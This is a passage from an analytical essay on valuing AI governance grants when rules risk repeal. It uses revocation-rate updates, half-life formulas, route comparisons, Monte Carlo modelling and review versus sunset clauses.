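A funder with one striking case and a rough idea of the usual rate can combine them by addition. The first step is to express the rough idea as if it were data, for example one revocation in 20 order-years, where an order-year is one order in force for one year. That is a rate of 0.05 a year. The 2023 executive order on AI then adds one revocation and 1.23 years:

(1 + 1) / (20 + 1.23) = 0.094 per year

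The case alone gives 1/1.23 = 0.81 per year, which implies a half-life of about ten months. The combined rate is far lower because a single revocation is weak evidence about a rate. The same formula follows from Bayes' rule if the hazard is constant and a gamma distribution describes the funder's initial uncertainty about it.

The funder also has to decide how much weight to give the initial belief. Ten revocations in 200 order-years is also a rate of 0.05, but adding the 2023 order raises it only to 0.055. The heavier weight would make sense if the 200 order-years came from orders much like the new one. Most past orders were routine, so the lighter weight seems better for a contested AI order.

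Because the rate is still uncertain after the update, the funder should average the survival curves rather than plug in 0.094. With the lighter weight, the update lowers the expected time an order is in force during its first ten years from 8.1 years to 6.8. An estimate based on the 2023 order alone would be 1.2 years.

Order-years are a poor unit when most of the risk comes with a change of president. By early December 2026, Trump's December 2025 order on state laws and his June 2026 order on model testing had been in force for a combined total of about a year and a half. Adding that time lowers the rate from 0.094 to 0.088, but the reduction is hardly justified because neither order has been through a change of president.

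Counting handovers to the other party avoids the problem. A typical order has roughly a 13% chance of revocation after one. If the funder gives this figure the weight of ten handovers, it counts as 1.3 revocations, and the 2023 order adds one more revocation in one more handover:

(1.3 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 21% per handover

Specific knowledge, such as the Republican platform's promise to repeal the 2023 order, should override this figure.

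### Famous reversals and the missing denominator

The 2023 order is well known partly because Trump revoked it. If it had stayed in force, far fewer people would cite it as evidence about how long AI rules last. Updating an estimate of repeal risk to include the revocation, but not the rules that have stayed in force, makes the estimate too high.

Suppose the order was one of ten on AI from the same period, that the other nine each lasted at least two years, and that the funder would have heard about any that a president revoked. The evidence is then one revocation in 1.23 + 9 × 2 = 19.2 order-years. Adding this to the initial belief gives a rate of 2/39.2 = 0.051 a year, so almost all of the increase disappears.

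The choice of cases can also distort estimates of the chance of adoption. Rethink Priorities cautions that all four ballot measures in its study passed. A funder who used only such cases to estimate the value of future campaigns would leave out the money spent on campaigns that lost.

A full list of enacted AI rules would supply the missing denominator. The AGORA database is a good place to start. Its entry for the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the dates of proposal and enactment, the body that enacted it and the full text. A researcher would take every rule enacted before a chosen date, whatever happened to it later, and group the rules by legal form. They would then check official sources for when each rule began to apply, when it ended and when any equivalent returned. Rules still in force would count up to the end of the study.

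The researcher would still need to use some judgement. Trump revoked dozens of orders in one document, so the researcher should not count the AI orders among them as independent events. The summary in the entry for the June order is machine-generated and an editor has not yet reviewed it, so the researcher should classify rules from their full texts.

The list should also include failed proposals, because whether they later succeed is the evidence for μ, the rate at which missing rules come into force. Most AI rules are only a few years old, so even a perfect list could show a high rate of early repeal but not whether the half-life is 30 years or 100.

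### One grant, three routes

Suppose a foundation is considering a $400,000 grant for research on incident reporting. The researchers can aim their work at the White House, a state legislature or Congress. P is again the grant's chance of changing the outcome on adoption, and h is the half-life of the effect, not of the rule's survival. If the effect shrinks at a constant rate, the formula for a grant's value gives

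expected extra years between dates a and b = P × (h / ln 2) × (2^(−a/h) − 2^(−b/h))

The values of P and h in the table are invented, but they reflect a common trade-off in which the easiest rule to adopt is also the easiest to repeal.

| Route | P | Half-life of effect | Extra years, years 0 to 5 | Extra years, years 5 to 10 | Extra years, first ten years | Extra years, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
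| Executive order | 4% | 1.5 years | 0.078 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| State statute | 2% | 6 years | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.119 | 0.173 |
| Federal statute | 0.5% | 30 years | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.216 |

Over the first ten years, the state statute is the best target and the executive order comes second. If the benefits fall only in years 5 to 10, the order drops to last place, behind the federal statute. The order delivers 91% of its ten-year value in the first five years, because its effect has halved more than three times by the end of year five. The federal statute's effect has shrunk by only 11% by then, so it delivers nearly half of its ten-year value in the second five years.

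The best route also changes with other time limits. The executive order is narrowly ahead if only the first five years matter, and the federal statute is best with no time limit. A foundation therefore can't rank the routes until it has estimated when the benefits will come. In this example, that estimate matters more than any small correction to a half-life.

A funder can work backwards from the table to see how wrong the inputs would have to be to change a decision. For the executive order to match the state statute over ten years, its P would have to be 5.5% instead of 4%, and any such guess could easily be off by that much. If only years 5 to 10 matter, its P would have to be 22%, so a funder could reject the executive order with some confidence.

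The table also gives a year of each rule the same value. A federal statute may cover more companies or carry larger penalties, but it would have to reduce risk 2.7 times as much per year to match the state statute over ten years. Wider coverage alone seems unlikely to achieve that for frontier developers, which operate nationally and already have to obey state laws.

Statutes also usually take effect later. If the order applies at once, the state law after one year and the federal law after three, the state law's ten-year figure falls from 0.119 to 0.112 and the federal law's from 0.045 to 0.032. The new figures exclude the risk of repeal during the wait. The ranking stays the same.

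All of these figures are small because P is small. If the rule leads to two repairs a year, aiming the $400,000 grant at the state legislature would produce an expected 0.24 repairs over ten years, at about $1.7 million each. The original example put the cost at $10,000 per repair because it assumed that the grant was certain to get the rule passed and that the rule would last twenty years.

### Replacing single numbers with ranges

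A Monte Carlo estimate shows how much the result depends on the guesses. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For the incident-reporting grant, each run could go as follows:

1. Draw the years in which serious accidents are most likely, and how much risk the rule would remove in each year.
2. Draw the winners of future elections and whether Congress preempts state AI laws. Use the same draw for all three routes.
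3. Draw P and the rates of repeal and later adoption, and link them to each other and to the politics, since a popular rule is more likely both to last and to pass anyway.
4. Follow two histories through the same later events, one in which the rule passes now and one in which it doesn't.
5. Add up the difference in risk between the two histories and multiply it by P.

The estimate is the average over all the runs. The spread shows how uncertain it is, and rerunning the model with one input fixed shows how much of the spread comes from that input.

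Doubling P doubles the value of the grant, because P multiplies the whole result. Doubling the risk that the rule removes each year also doubles the grant's value. The effect of doubling the half-life varies much more.

| Change in half-life | First ten years: value multiplied by | Years 5 to 10 only: value multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 1.5 to 3 years | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| State statute, 6 to 12 years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
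| Federal statute, 30 to 60 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A policy's half-life matters most when it is short compared with the wait for the benefits. A funder who cares about years 5 to 10 would gain more from doubling the executive order's half-life than from doubling its chance of adoption. But even with the doubled half-life, the order would add only 0.037 years in that period, less than the state statute would. Research into whether the federal statute's half-life is 30 or 60 years would be almost worthless to a funder with a ten-year horizon.

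The width of each input's range also matters. For the state statute, varying the half-life from 3 to 12 years changes the ten-year result by a factor of less than two, while varying P from 0.5% to 8% changes it by a factor of sixteen. Dickens found a similar pattern in the model of Bores's campaign, where the cost of winning one more vote had a tenfold range and mattered far more than any other input.

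Estimates of P can change a lot on review. An early version of Tan's soda-tax estimate put advocacy's chance of success at 55%, and the later report put it at 9%. The time horizon can matter even more. A reader calculated that counting only the first ten years of benefits would reduce the value of soda-tax advocacy to about 4% of CEARCH's estimate. For most AI governance grants, evaluators should probably spend more time on P, the yearly benefit and the timing of the danger than on the hazard rate, except when a rule is fragile and its benefits are years away.

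### What research keeps after repeal

Research can still be useful after the rule it helped to create is repealed. Officials elsewhere may reuse the draft text, companies may keep using a test, and the people who did the work may go on to do more. Research can also be useful if no rule ever passes.

This second possibility can be worth more than the grant's effect on the rule. In the example, the grant has only a 2% chance of changing whether the state adopts the statute, so it adds only 0.119 years of the rule over ten years. Suppose the research also leads some companies to keep better accident records, with or without a law, and that this is worth 5% as much as the full rule for three years. That adds the equivalent of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years of the rule. This benefit is the same whichever route the researchers aim for, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it could change whether the foundation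 makes the grant.

Such benefits are also easy to imagine but hard to check. An evaluator should ask who would use the work and what they would use without it. If another group is about to publish an equally good accident database, the extra value is close to zero.

One rough way to value the people a grant trains is by what a funder would otherwise pay to get them. Neyman's self-described wild guess is that creating one additional career in AI governance focused on existential risk costs $500,000 to $1 million. At that price, a 10% chance that the $400,000 grant creates such a career is worth $50,000 to $100,000. The evaluator can subtract this amount from the grant's cost or add it to the benefits, but not both.

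Reusable text needs more care because the estimate may already include its value. Suppose that with the grant, a law is in force for two years, is repealed for three, and then returns for five because officials can reuse the old draft. Without the grant, the state would have passed the law in year seven. Over ten years, the law is in force for seven years with the grant and three without it, so the grant adds four. Two of these come from the law's first period in force, and two from its return in year five instead of year seven.

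An evaluator who has already counted those four years should not add a bonus for reusable text, because the four years already include the text's value, which is the law's earlier return. Crediting the grant with all five years after the law's return would also be wrong, because the law would have been in force for three of them anyway. A separate bonus is justified only for other uses of the text, such as another state copying the draft.

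Officials seem to have reused little of the 2023 order's wording when federal AI testing returned in 2026, which is a reason for a grant estimate to give little credit for text that might be reused after a repeal.

Two funders can also claim credit for the same years. If one foundation pays for the draft and another pays for the campaign that revives it, the law might not have returned without both grants, so each foundation can truthfully say that its grant made the difference. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would divide the credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates calculating them as even less possible than running randomized trials. A foundation deciding on one grant doesn't need to divide the credit, because it only has to ask what would happen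 if it said no. But adding both foundations' claims together would overstate what the field has achieved.

### Common errors

An evaluator who applies both a half-life and a speed-up assumption can deduct the same loss twice. Freitas-Groff's 50-year half-life already allows for proposals that fail and pass later, and so does the six-year half-life in the example. With no time limit, the six-year half-life implies 8.7 extra years for each successful adoption. Stopping the count after five years, on the grounds that the rule would have come by then, cuts this to 3.8 years and deducts later adoption a second time.

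Stopping after five years is reasonable if the benefits end then, for example because the technology has changed. Within a speed-up period, it is also fine to apply a repeal rate from revocation records, because those records don't include later adoption.

A flat discount for repeal causes a different problem because it ignores when the benefit comes. Under the odds that Ackva and colleagues give for executive rules, a policy that starts in 2025 is in force for an expected 6.75 of the 11 years to the end of 2035. A flat 50% discount gives 5.5 years, which isn't far off. But the flat discount gives half the value these odds imply if all the benefit comes before 2029, and twice the value they imply if it all comes after 2032.

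Treating state laws as independent ignores their shared risk of preemption, so a Monte Carlo model should draw Congress's decision on whether to preempt them once per run, not once per state. Shared risk recently hurt climate funders. According to Founders Pledge's *This Moment in Climate Action*, the mainstream climate community invested almost exclusively in coalitions and strategies suited to favourable conditions, and those conditions then disappeared.

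### When a lasting rule does harm

If a rule turns out to do more harm than good, b(t) is negative and each extra year it stays in force makes things worse. A rule that was sensible at first can also become harmful, for example by requiring companies to spend their safety budget on a test that newer models can easily pass without being safe.

People can disagree about whether even a simple policy does more good than harm. Daniel Filan, commenting on Tan's report, calculated that the lost freedom to buy sugary drinks might outweigh the health benefits of a soda tax. Tan agreed that one of the calculations almost certainly contained a mistake but didn't accept Filan's conclusion, and the report now values the lost freedom at 0.4% of the health benefit. If Filan was right, the tax would do more net harm the longer it lasted.

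The uncertainty is greater for AI. *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a tool for comparing very different kinds of charity, has placeholder values for a large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Under these values, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it does have an effect, a 30% chance of making things worse. The developers ask users to take all the default values lightly, so these are not findings, but a funder should have estimates of this kind in mind.

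Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 30% chance of doing one unit of harm. If it stays in force for twenty years regardless, its expected value is 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 units. Now suppose that legislators review it after four years, repeal it if it is harmful, and mistakenly repeal 15% of good rules as well. The expected value rises to

0.7 × (4 + 0.85 × 16) − 0.3 × 4 = 11.1 units

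A review clause is more useful when the rule is more likely to be harmful and when legislators can recognise harmful rules. If they repeal only half of the harmful ones, the value falls to 8.7, barely better than no review. If they repeal all of them, the review is worth having unless it also ends more than 43% of good rules. If only 10% of rules are harmful, that limit drops to 11%.

Whether a law survives also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses unless legislators renew it, while a review clause leaves it in force unless they change it. Most policies seem to stay in place because people lose interest in them, but the same loss of interest would end a law with a sunset clause. That is dangerous for a safety rule with few organised defenders. A review clause is safer, although it still gives opponents a date to campaign around, as Colorado's postponement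 did.

Repeal risk also limits the damage from bad policies, which makes fighting them less valuable. Ackva and colleagues advised climate funders against putting more money into opposing Trump's removal of climate regulations, partly because a later president would probably restore them. They added that companies would expect the regulations to return and invest less in fossil fuels than the models assumed. An AI funder deciding whether to fight a harmful rule should likewise count its harm only for the years it is likely to last.

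Some rules need more review than others. If a duty to report incidents turns out to be useless, the main harm is extra paperwork. A rule that prescribes a particular test or a fixed computing threshold can do more damage as the technology changes. Legislators can put the basic duty in a statute and leave the technical details to regulations that officials can update. Officials need to be able to adjust those details in either direction, whereas the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold could be raised but not lowered.
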